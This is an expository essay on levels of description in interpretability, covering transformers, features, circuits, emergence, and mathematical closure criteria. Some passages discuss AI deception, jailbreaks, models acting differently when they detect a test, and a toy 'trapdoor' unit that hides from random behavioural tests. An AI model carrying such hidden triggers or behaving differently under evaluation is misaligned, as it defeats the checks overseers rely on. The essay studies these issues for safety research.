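# Higher-level descriptions of large neural networks and how to test them

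## What a level of description is

A level of description is a set of variables, and rules relating them, that people use to describe a whole system at a chosen degree of detail. Meteorologists describe the atmosphere by fronts and humidity rather than molecules, and economists describe a country by prices and unemployment rather than individual shoppers. Researchers also have to choose a level of description for large neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers can print out every number inside such a network, but the numbers alone explain almost nothing to a reader. Researchers have therefore looked for larger units. Some are modest, such as a pattern of numbers that stands for a concept, or a group of components that carries out one task. Others are more ambitious, such as a "workspace" that makes information available to the whole network, or a "persona"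 that accounts for how a chatbot behaves across many conversations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by what happens inside them, have to decide whether they need these more ambitious descriptions and how to tell a true one from one that is merely convenient.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, networks that take in a text and give a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The description of the architecture that follows comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

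The network first uses a table (the embedding) to turn each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each block has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of simple units called neurons. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector at a token's position is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and all communication between layers goes through it. After the last block, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and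 runs the network again.

Only the attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For the token at position i, a head compares that token's vector with the vectors at its own and all earlier positions, and gives each position j a share Aᵢⱼ, with the shares summing to one. It then adds to position i the vector

O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

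where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and V and O are matrices of fixed numbers. The shares determine where the information comes from; V and O determine which information the head copies and in what form it arrives. A network with no layers at all, only an embedding and an unembedding, could do no better than learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The entries of V, O, the embedding table and the other matrices are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input. All the activations on that input make up the network's microstate. With 96 layers, a residual stream of 10,000 numbers per token and a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream alone has nearly a billion values. The MLP neurons add more, since an MLP typically has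 four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Features and circuits

Finding out what each neuron stands for usually doesn't work as a way to shorten this description, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Attention heads have the same problem. Much research has therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the vector space, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as being in French. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time.

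To look for features, researchers train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, called latents. Its second layer, the decoder, approximates the original vector as a sum of directions, one for each active latent. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the vector accurately with as few active latents as possible, and researchers hope that each latent will then match one recognisable property.

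The hope is partly borne out, and Sharkey and colleagues list the ways in which it is not. When researchers replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The latents also depend on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack good latents for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. Researchers also have no agreed formal definition of a feature. A list of features is therefore already a lossy redescription of the network, so it is not a secure basis for more speculative levels of description.

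A catalogue of features also leaves out how the network computes one feature from another. Circuits describe this. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out one task. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in small attention-only models are a simple case. One head passes each token's identity to the next position. A head in a later layer uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This requires two attention layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two.

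### Three meanings of "level"

People rank things as higher or lower level for quite different reasons, even though features, circuits and personas seem to form a single ladder. In *Levels* (2015), Craver suggests asking of any such ranking what kind of thing it ranks and what makes one item higher than another.

The neuroscientist David Marr ranked descriptions of an information-processing system by the question they answer. His computational level concerns what the system computes and why, his algorithmic level the steps and representations by which it does so, and his implementation level the physical form that carries them out. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want interpretability researchers to adopt the scheme, illustrate it with a cash register. It performs addition. It may do so on decimal numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying, or on binary ones. And it may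 consist of gears or of silicon. For a language model, a claim at the computational level would be that it completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level the claim might be that it locates the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match; at the implementation level, that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. (A chip designer would put the implementation lower still, in memory and processors. For interpretability the weights and activations are usually low enough.)

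Craver himself focuses on levels of mechanism, which rank wholes and their working parts. His example is a rat learning its way through a maze. One component is the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a map of the maze. A component of the mapping is the strengthening of connections between certain cells, and a component of the strengthening is the opening of particular receptor molecules. An item is one level down only if it is inside the whole and contributes to what the whole is doing. Such levels are therefore local. Craver holds, for instance, that the hippocampus and the filtering units of the kidney have no ranking relative to each other, since neither is part of the other. Likewise, an attention head is at a lower level than the induction circuit it belongs to, but has no ranking relative to a neuron elsewhere in the network.

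Coarse-graining ranks descriptions of the same whole by their resolution, rather than ranking questions or parts. From here on, "level" has this meaning unless another sense is named. A persona, if there is such a thing, would be a short description of the whole network rather than a component located somewhere in it.

### A gas as the plain case

A litre of air holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Its microstate is the position and momentum of every molecule. Its temperature and pressure are macro-variables, which can be computed from the microstate and take the same value for an enormous number of different microstates. Swapping the velocities of two molecules changes the microstate but not the temperature. Coarse-graining groups microstates, here by temperature and pressure, and records only which group the gas is in. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on assessing whether AI systems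 are conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) stress that coarse-graining is a well-defined mathematical operation, not a loose way of speaking.

Temperature and pressure form a level, rather than just two summary statistics, because rules connect them. In a sealed rigid container, warming the air from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by a tenth, whichever molecules take up the energy. Most coarse-grainings support no such rule. For example, we could tag a single molecule and record only whether it is in the left or right half of the container. This also sorts all microstates into groups, but the molecule's current side is a poor guide to where the molecule will be a moment later. A better prediction requires its velocity and the paths of the molecules it is about to hit. The tagged molecule's side lacks closure, the property that the macro-variables predict their own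 future as well as the microstate does.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside to see what changes. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, point out that it is almost impossible to alter the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water but easy to raise the temperature of the whole glass. In a neural network, by contrast, researchers can overwrite any single activation, but it is often unclear what they would have to overwrite to set a macro-variable. Setting a macro-variable always means changing the microstate. As Craver says, temperature consists in the motion of the molecules and is not produced by it, as heat is by friction, so nobody can change the temperature and leave the molecules as they were. There are also countless ways to warm a gas by ten degrees, and the rule about pressure is useful because it holds for practically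 all of them. Causal abstraction, the relation that holds when interventions on a high-level model match the corresponding interventions on the low-level system, formalizes the requirement that a rule hold across different ways of making the same high-level change.

In these terms, Marr's levels are a special case. Chandaria and colleagues restate them as two maps, one from each detailed implementation to the algorithm it runs and one from each algorithm to the function it computes. Both maps are many-to-one. For example, a laptop and a person with index cards can run the same sorting procedure, and several procedures will sort the same list. The form of the maps alone implies that nothing can change at the higher level without a change at the lower one, which philosophers call supervenience, and that one higher-level state can have many different realisations below it.

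The restatement is useful, but it simplifies practice. Craver notes that a procedure for subtraction performs division if its inputs are logarithms, since the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of the logarithms. What an algorithm computes therefore depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and the maps are well defined only once that interpretation is fixed. A cash register has the interpretation printed on its keys, but a researcher has to supply one for a trained network. Marr's levels form a single ordering, but coarse-grainings in general need not. Grouping the states of a gas by temperature alone and grouping them by pressure alone are both coarser than grouping them by the pair, but neither is coarser than the other. Two candidate levels for a language model, meaning proposed higher-level descriptions that have not yet passed any tests, could be related in the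 same way.

### Two senses of emergence

Many scientists call a higher level emergent when a coarser description works in its own terms. In AI, the word also has a second, largely unrelated use. In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability of language models as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, notes that Wei and colleagues cited the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is Different". That essay is also a founding text for the older sense, which makes the two senses easier to confuse.

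Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish the two senses. Their example of the newer sense is three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Some of the suddenness in results like these may come from the scoring. If a sum counts as right only when all three digits are right, and errors on the digits are independent, those scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit, which is a much more gradual climb. Researchers still dispute how much this explains, but the older sense doesn't depend on the answer. Fluid dynamics describes water by bulk quantities, without mentioning molecules, and this doesn't require the fluid to appear abruptly as molecules are added. Conversely, a leap in a test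 score doesn't show whether the network's insides have a compact description. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where good performance goes together with new coarse-grained representations inside the network. Here it has only the older sense.

That sense does not imply that the higher level is irreducible. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a program that executes c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, and not on further details of the transistors that hold them. Yet an engineer can explain, transistor by transistor, why c came out as it did. Users of a self-sufficient level can ignore the details below it for their purposes, but those details may still explain it. Physicists, for example, derive the gas law from the motion of molecules. Craver separates the ordinary emergence that comes from organisation from what he calls the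 "spooky" kind, in which a property of the whole has no explanation in its organised parts. Two crossed toothpicks can act as a lever, which one alone cannot do, and their arrangement explains why. An argument that a network has a real higher level needs only this ordinary kind of emergence.

The gas is a misleading example in one respect. Averages over its molecules work so well because the molecules are nearly interchangeable, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network individually. Krakauer and colleagues draw a general distinction between physical systems, where order arises from many simple and similar parts, and systems that learn or evolve, which take their structure from a complicated environment. Learning or evolving systems can still have global properties that make the details irrelevant, but a claim that they do has to cover both the global property and the local mechanism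 behind it. Researchers have to establish case by case whether a language model has good macro-variables.

### Whether a level is needed and whether it is real

Whether interpretability needs higher levels at all, or whether working out features and circuits would be enough, depends on what people want to do with a network and how much detail they can handle. Whether a particular proposed level is real is a separate question, and the answer depends on the network. A level is real, in the sense meant here, if its variables obey the rules claimed for them, interventions on those variables have the effects the description predicts, and what the description leaves out makes no difference.

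Whether a higher-level description is correct is a separate question from whether anyone needs it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers recognised only afterwards. That description of the network is correct, but someone who just wants the answer to a sum can run the network without it. Nobody can read through a billion activations, which is a good reason to want a shorter description of a large model. But this reason applies equally to every short description available, including those that contradict one another, so it doesn't show which are correct.

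## The arguments for and against needing higher levels

The case for higher levels usually starts from the length of a low-level account, but it needs several further steps. Most writers defend only some of them. Put together, the steps make this argument:

1. A full low-level account of a large model is too long for anyone to use.
2. Scientists predict and control other systems with very many parts through coarser variables.
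3. Training gives large networks the same kind of organisation as those systems, so good coarse variables exist for networks too.
4. So the best way to state some facts that matter for safety, such as whether a model tends to deceive its users, is at a higher level.

### How long is too long

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the size of a model with the length of an explanation that a person can keep in mind. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A description that short would have to compress the weights by a factor of about a billion. They doubt this is possible, since a model that a paragraph could explain would probably not have needed so many weights. Attempts on real models have also been slow. They cite a 2023 study of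 Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The size comparison counts against a paragraph about a persona as much as against one about circuits. A higher-level description, like the gas law, can be short only because it answers fewer questions. A reader also needs less information to answer a single question than the size of the file suggests. For example, an induction head uses many thousands of weights, but a few sentences can explain what it does.

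Whether an account is too long also depends on who has to read it. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay on the long-term goals of circuit research, Olah (2023) considers having other AI systems do the reading. He thinks this may be necessary but would rather avoid it, partly because people would then have to trust one model's audit of another. He compares the result to the four-colour theorem, which has a computer proof that no human can understand.

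The length of lower-level descriptions therefore gives people with limited time and memory a practical need for higher levels, but it doesn't show that anyone needs them in principle. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) seem to make the stronger claim in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* when they write that, because of emergence, we can learn little about how a network behaves from lower-level descriptions. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a computer works out a network's behaviour from its weights every time it runs the network. But each run covers only one input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and no computer will ever run them all. Olah would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. Such claims cover inputs that nobody has tried, so they have to rest on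 a generalisation that treats many inputs, or many internal states, as alike. This is still a practical need, but faster computers won't remove it.

### The analogy with other sciences

The best-known support for the idea that coarser variables will help comes from physics. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" in Anderson's slogan "More is Different" to mean new coarse-grained variables, and new rules for them, that let a theory ignore microscopic detail. Engineers can therefore build a bridge without using quantum mechanics. Krakauer and colleagues also give examples from biology. Someone who wants to know how birds fly should start with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers, and a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

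Nobody in this debate disputes these cases, but they favor higher levels less clearly than they seem to. He and colleagues also cite flocking, and say that nobody could discover a rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" by studying an individual bird. Yet it is a rule for individual birds, and Craig Reynolds, who simulated flocks in 1987, used a few such rules to produce the motion of the whole flock. His simulation therefore explains the flock through its parts, and the example supports studying those parts together. The sample of sciences is also biased, since textbooks rarely describe the systems for which people looked for coarse variables and found none.

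### Whether training produces good coarse variables

The argument depends most on the claim that trained networks have the right kind of organisation. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott give two reasons to believe it. The first is that networks, like brains and the weather, consist of huge numbers of components joined by weak nonlinear connections. The second is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. The layer result is evidence that some low-level detail makes little difference, but it doesn't identify the coarse variables that do matter, and a network with a lot of duplicated machinery would behave the same way.

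Krakauer and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They list five conditions and think the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold. The first is scaling, where adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a short description. The second is criticality, where the reorganisation is rapid, as when water freezes. The third is compression, where the system itself uses a condensed representation and performs better because of it. The fourth is novel bases, where the system has developed a small internal "alphabet" in which it encodes many regularities. The fifth is generalisation, where abilities that arose on one task can be used for different ones.

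By this standard, Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence on language models suggestive but incomplete. Their main example of compression is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contain a representation of the current board, which seems to be a coarse-grained model of the game built by the network. But another study concluded that this model is a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that it causes the network's predictions weak. They also give little weight to double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, because ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern. They take more seriously unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images. In that network, the peak in the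 error coincided with a qualitative change in how the network encodes its features.

Krakauer and colleagues point out that sudden jumps in test scores don't meet the standard either, since a program may start to work only when its last piece is in place. They also note that a network that learns from a rich enough body of text might acquire an internal variable for every distinction in the text, and would then neither form nor need a coarse-grained model.

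Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, is more confident that a higher-level theory is both necessary and within reach. He accepts the successes of circuit research. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, researchers found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that identify who receives the milk in a sentence where John and Mary go shopping and John gives some milk away. But Kelly argues that a complete catalogue of circuits would not be a theory of the model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. Some of a model's most important failures, such as an ability that vanishes when someone rewords the question, arise from many components interacting, and no single circuit explains them.

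Kelly wants a "middle-level" theory to explain why training a network to predict text gives it such rich representations, how local mechanisms combine into overall behaviour, when a representation inside the network actually contributes to the output, and why some structures appear suddenly during training. He proposes that language models are "large-scale representational compression systems", but acknowledges that this only partly meets his requirements. The proposal also names a kind of system without giving variables or rules that anyone could test, so it is not yet a level of description.

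One of Kelly's arguments gives a reason for pessimism. He uses the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, to explain why networks have so many features. Under this law, a system can control or match its environment only if it has at least as much internal variety as the environment does. A network that predicts human writing must therefore contain an enormous number of distinctions. Kelly notes that the law sets only a minimum and doesn't determine which structures develop. But if the minimum is that high, a handful of macro-variables is unlikely to cover everything a language model does. A description with a narrower purpose, such as predicting when a model will refuse a request, would avoid this problem.

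Even if good coarse variables exist, they may not be the ones that matter for safety. Zhonghao He and colleagues use deception to illustrate Marr's three levels. A researcher can ask what counts as lying for an AI system, how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which attention heads and network layers produce the deception. Most research, they say, has concentrated on the last question, and they are right that a list of heads doesn't settle what lying is. But Marr's levels are a ranking of questions, and a good question about the whole model need not have a matching macro-variable inside the model. A persona might be such a variable, as might one of the three layers into which Jan Kulveit divides a chatbot's psychology, but researchers would have to find this out by experiment.

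### Whether low-level work has to come first

Olah shares the hope for larger structures. He and his colleagues once wondered whether a neural network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system. In vision models, they found families of features that vary along a single dimension, such as orientation or hue. They also found that in networks with separate branches, similar neurons tended to collect in the same branch. He suspects that superposition hides comparable structures in language models, but he doesn't think researchers can safely look for them directly.

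He illustrates the danger with a vision model that recognises dogs. Researchers who expect it to contain a dog-head detector may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations in one layer. The probe will succeed even at a layer that has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. The researchers will then wrongly conclude that this layer contains a dog-head detector, which appears only in a later layer. Large networks compute so many correlated things that researchers can easily find support for a plausible but false hypothesis.

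Claims about a small enough circuit are almost a matter of mathematical proof. Olah wants them to serve as a foundation, like axioms for mathematicians or machine instructions for programmers, who rarely work at that level but can return to it when they need to check something.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, reply that bottom-up work makes untested assumptions too. Researchers have to choose which components and behaviours to study, and they often choose a level of abstraction because earlier studies used it. Some assumed that single neurons were the right unit, until work on superposition suggested directions instead. Neuroscientists made a similar assumption about the connectome, the full map of a brain's connections, and Vilas and colleagues cite the judgement that such projects "overpromised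 and underdelivered". In speech research, a higher-level idea helped. Scientists had long supposed that listeners must divide the stream of sound into segments. To find out how the brain does this, they studied rhythms in large groups of neurons rather than the wiring of individual circuits.

These positions mostly concern different stages of research, since one is about forming hypotheses and the other is about testing them. The speech example shows that a good hypothesis can come from a higher level of description, and the dog heads show that fitting the recorded activations is not enough reason to believe one. To test a hypothesis, researchers have to change activations and see whether the predicted effects follow. This requires low-level access to the network but not a complete catalogue of its circuits. Both sides could accept every premise of the argument for higher levels and still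 disagree about how to establish that a particular coarse variable exists.

Olah also thinks low-level theories can predict where higher-level ones fail. The ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and explaining that exception requires a finer-grained theory. Similarly, induction heads in language models can explain a visible bump in the curve that shows prediction error falling during training.

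### Failures too narrow for an average

In safety work, the exceptions may be what people most need to know about. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and a single odd sentence can be enough. A quantity that averages over millions of activations may barely change when a jailbreak succeeds. This is an objection to the analogy with other sciences. An engineer can ignore a freak arrangement of molecules in a gas because it will almost never occur, but people search for jailbreaks and can reuse the ones they find.

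Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point in the AI Frontiers essay, although they direct it at circuits. They argue that any compressed account loses the long tail of unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases. They recommend a top-down alternative called representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. But representation engineering also compresses the network, so the same worry applies.

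Supporters of higher levels can answer that a macro-variable need not be an average. One odd sentence might shift the whole network into a different coarse state, such as a persona that no longer refuses anything, and a variable that tracked the persona would reflect the change. Researchers can measure whether narrow causes have such broad effects for each kind of failure. Physicists also have methods, such as renormalisation, for working out how much the discarded detail can matter.

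How much detail an explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that guarantees about a critical AI system may require very precise explanations, while rougher ones might be enough for monitoring or steering a model.

### What if people cannot understand the right level?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider a more basic way for interpretability to fail. A model may use concepts that its human interpreter lacks. The interpreter may come to understand some of them, given effort or a good explanation. Others, called alien concepts, affect the model's computation but could never be grasped by any human. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, nobody will be able to explain it. Interpretability researchers therefore have to assume that it doesn't, which they call the Principle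 of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for a model's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures and don't argue for either.

A network might have macro-variables that follow exact rules but correspond to nothing people have a name for. Engineers could still compute such a variable, watch it and perhaps set it, much as a driver can respond to a warning light without knowing what it measures. This would be consistent with the claim that training produces good coarse variables, but would cast doubt on how much people could learn from them about safety. A network in which every distinction mattered to the output would instead have no coarse variables to compute, and better teaching wouldn't help people understand it.

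### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, agree that researchers have to study the whole system, but doubt that they should start with its internals. They criticise attempts to find a model's beliefs, desires and intentions among its activations. Even if a probe finds a direction that separates the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false, the model might not believe the statements it treats as true. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Beliefs stay fairly constant across situations and respond to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and observe how the system behaves. Friedman and Duede think existing probes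 are too coarse to make this distinction.

They take their model from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they produce. When two meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

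Some questions about a model can be answered from its behavior alone. Friedman and Duede describe experiments in which Geng and colleagues asked language models for their views on moral and political topics, let them debate or read about the topic, and then asked again. The models' stated views and choices of action both shifted, the stated views significantly. Someone who wants to know whether to trust a model late in a long conversation can use that result without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

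On this approach, useful descriptions can be coarse, but their variables need not be internal to the model. Friedman and Duede concede that what a model does in one context may not carry over to another, and regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. They recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. But a severe test of behaviour is hard to design if the model may act differently when it detects the test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, instead emphasise the model's internals. They argue that knowing why a model behaves as it does can be as important as measuring what it does, and that explanations could provide a richer form of evaluation than test scores. They add that people would first have to trust interpretability.

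### Two criteria for a real level

That trust requires a standard for when a higher-level description is true, and two ideas from philosophy are useful here. Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern concerns prediction. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw data and still predicts them, perhaps with a few errors. James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance concerns causes. Changes to the macro-variables must change the effect in question, and once someone holds the macro-variables fixed, further changes to the detail must make no difference to it. For a network without randomness, let X(m) be the value of the macro-variables in microstate m and E(m) the effect. Conditional irrelevance then requires that E(m) = E(m′) whenever X(m) = X(m′). (Information closure is a related mathematical condition, for predicting a system over time.)

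A small invented network shows how the two criteria can give different results. Each of its ten detectors takes the value 1 if a message contains a particular complaint word and 0 if it doesn't. An output unit adds the ten values and flags the message as a complaint if the total is above 5.5. The detectors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible microstates, so a full table of the network's behaviour has 1,024 rows. The macro-variable is N, the number of detectors that are on, and the rule is that the network flags a message when N is at least 6.

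This rule is one line long and predicts every row correctly, so N is a real pattern. N also passes Woodward's test, because raising it from 5 to 6 always changes the output, while turning one detector off and another on keeps N the same and never changes the output.

Now suppose researchers only have messages whose words come in fixed pairs, so that detectors 1 to 5 always match detectors 6 to 10. Let M be the number of detectors that are on among the first five. On these messages N = 2M, so the rule "flag when M is at least 3" makes no mistakes. M also has only 6 possible values, compared with 11 for N, so it looks like an even better summary of the data. But when a message turns on detectors 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, the network flags it, and if researchers then switch off 6, 7 and 8, the flag disappears even though M is still 3. M leaves out something that affects the flag, and recording more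 messages of the same kind would never have revealed this. The mistake about the dog-head detector is the same one on a larger scale.

The last version of the network has a trapdoor, a hidden unit that turns on only when detectors 1, 3, 4 and 8 are on and the other six are off, and that then adds 2 to the total. The total for this microstate is now 6, so the network flags it although N is only 4. The rule about N is still right for the other 1,023 of the 1,024 microstates. Even with a note about the exception, the rule is far shorter than the table, so N is still a real pattern. Strictly speaking, N now fails conditional irrelevance, since turning detector 8 off and detector 9 on in that microstate keeps N at 4 but removes the flag. Only one of the 210 microstates with N = 4 behaves differently.

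N is still good enough as a rough guide to the network, but not for someone who fears that an attacker will look for the exception. Behavioural tests may not help much either, because if every microstate is equally likely, 100 random test messages will miss the trapdoor about nine times in ten.

Adding a second macro-variable, T, which is 1 for the trapdoor pattern and 0 otherwise, solves the problem. Together N and T take only 12 combinations of values, and the pair passes both tests. A narrow failure can therefore refute one higher-level description without refuting a slightly longer one. It is hard to discover that T is missing, because N gives no evidence of it. Researchers could try every input to ten detectors but not every input to a language model, so unless they happened to try the right prompt, they would have to find T by examining the network's internals.

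## Mathematical criteria for a self-sufficient level

The complaint network takes in a message, gives one answer and stops. Many systems with higher-level descriptions keep running. A good description of such a system should also let us predict its variables' later values from their current ones. Researchers have proposed several mathematical conditions for this, which can be compared using a very small system.

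The system has four microstates and moves in steps. From state 1, 2 or 3, the next state is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. From state 4, the system stays at 4. Someone starts the system in a state picked uniformly at random and then watches it.

### Information closure

Let X be the microstate and Z a macro-variable computed from it, such as the group that the current state belongs to. Z has information closure if, for an observer who knows the past of Z, the past of X adds nothing to the prediction of Z's future. As a formula:

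I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely options has two.

The grouping {1,2,3} and {4} is closed. The system never moves from one group to the other, so the current group determines all later groups. When the groups have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the uncertainty about the next group is 0.81 bits. Knowing the current group removes all of it, as does knowing the microstate.

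The grouping {1,2} and {3,4} is not closed. If the observer has just seen the second group, the system may be in state 3, from which it leaves the group with probability 2/3, or in state 4, from which it never leaves. After one observation, the current group gives 0.08 bits of information about the next group, while the current microstate gives 0.31 bits. A longer record of groups narrows this gap with every step, but only an infinitely long record would eliminate it. Seeing the first group once permanently rules out state 4, and after the second group has been seen three times in a row, state 4 has probability 9/10.

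A stricter condition requires that the macro-variable's future be predicted from its current value alone. The four-state system is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for its next state depend only on its current state. A grouping of a Markov chain is strongly lumpable if, for any two groups G and H, every state in G has the same total probability of moving into H. The groups then form a Markov chain of their own. Rosas and colleagues give the smallest case, a chain with states a, b and c in which a and b form one group. The grouping is closed if a and b have the same probability of moving to c.

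The four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and six of these are strongly lumpable. State 4 is on its own in five of them, and it doesn't matter how the other three are grouped, since they behave alike. The sixth puts all four states into one group.

Strong lumpability depends only on the transition probabilities, so it also covers states the system never visits. The information formula depends on how often states occur, so a variable like the complaint network's misleading count M can satisfy it if the microstates that would show M to be misleading never occur. To infer Woodward's conditional irrelevance from closure, a researcher has to know what happens in states missing from the data.

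### Causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues define two further kinds of closure using causal states, an idea from time series analysis. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen later. In the four-state system, all pasts that end in 1, 2 or 3 form one causal state, and all pasts that end in 4 form another. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the ε-machine of the process, which is the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as possible.

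Rosas and colleagues build two such machines for a macro-variable. One sorts the macro-variable's pasts by what they predict about its future, and the other sorts the microstate's pasts by what they predict about that same future. The macro-variable has causal closure if the states of the two machines match one to one, because then its own past contains every distinction that matters for its future. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to information closure.

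"Causal" is a strong word for a condition equivalent to one about prediction. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the condition supports conclusions about interventions only if the microscopic description is complete and its probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. Otherwise, it gives the best guess from the available data.

Computational closure is weaker. It requires only that the causal states of the macro-variable can be obtained by grouping the causal states of the microscopic process. In one of their counterexamples, a chain moves from state a or c to a or b with equal probability, and from b or d to c or d with equal probability. The macro-variable groups a with b and c with d. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups is statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin. Its ε-machine has a single state, so the grouping is computationally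 closed. But the current microstate determines the next group, so it provides one bit of information about that group that the past groups don't.

Some useless levels also satisfy closure. A component that is pure noise is closed because nothing, including the microstate, predicts it. A variable that always has the same value is closed too. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, note that collapsing all microstates into one passes tests of consistency between levels. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing the machines. They count closed levels with the same machine as one computation, and levels whose machine has a single state as no computation. In the four-state system, the five closed groupings that keep state 4 separate all have the same two causal states, so they count as one computation.

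### Closed levels from symmetry

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, offers an explanation of why some systems have closed levels. A symmetry in his sense is a way of relabelling the microstates that leaves every transition probability unchanged:

p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x)

where g is the relabelling, x the current state and x′ the next. Any set of such relabellings that forms a mathematical group sorts the microstates into orbits, which are sets of states that the relabellings turn into one another. Rosas proves that, for a Markov process, the variable that records only the current orbit is informationally closed. He also gives a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient, in which the transition probabilities have to match only after averaging over relabelled versions of what happens next.

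In the four-state system, any reshuffling of the labels 1, 2 and 3 is a symmetry. The orbits are {1,2,3} and {4}, the closed grouping from before. Allowing only the swap of 1 and 2 gives the orbits {1,2}, {3} and {4}, a finer grouping that is also closed. Smaller sets of symmetries give finer levels, and the different sets together produce all the closed groupings except the trivial one.

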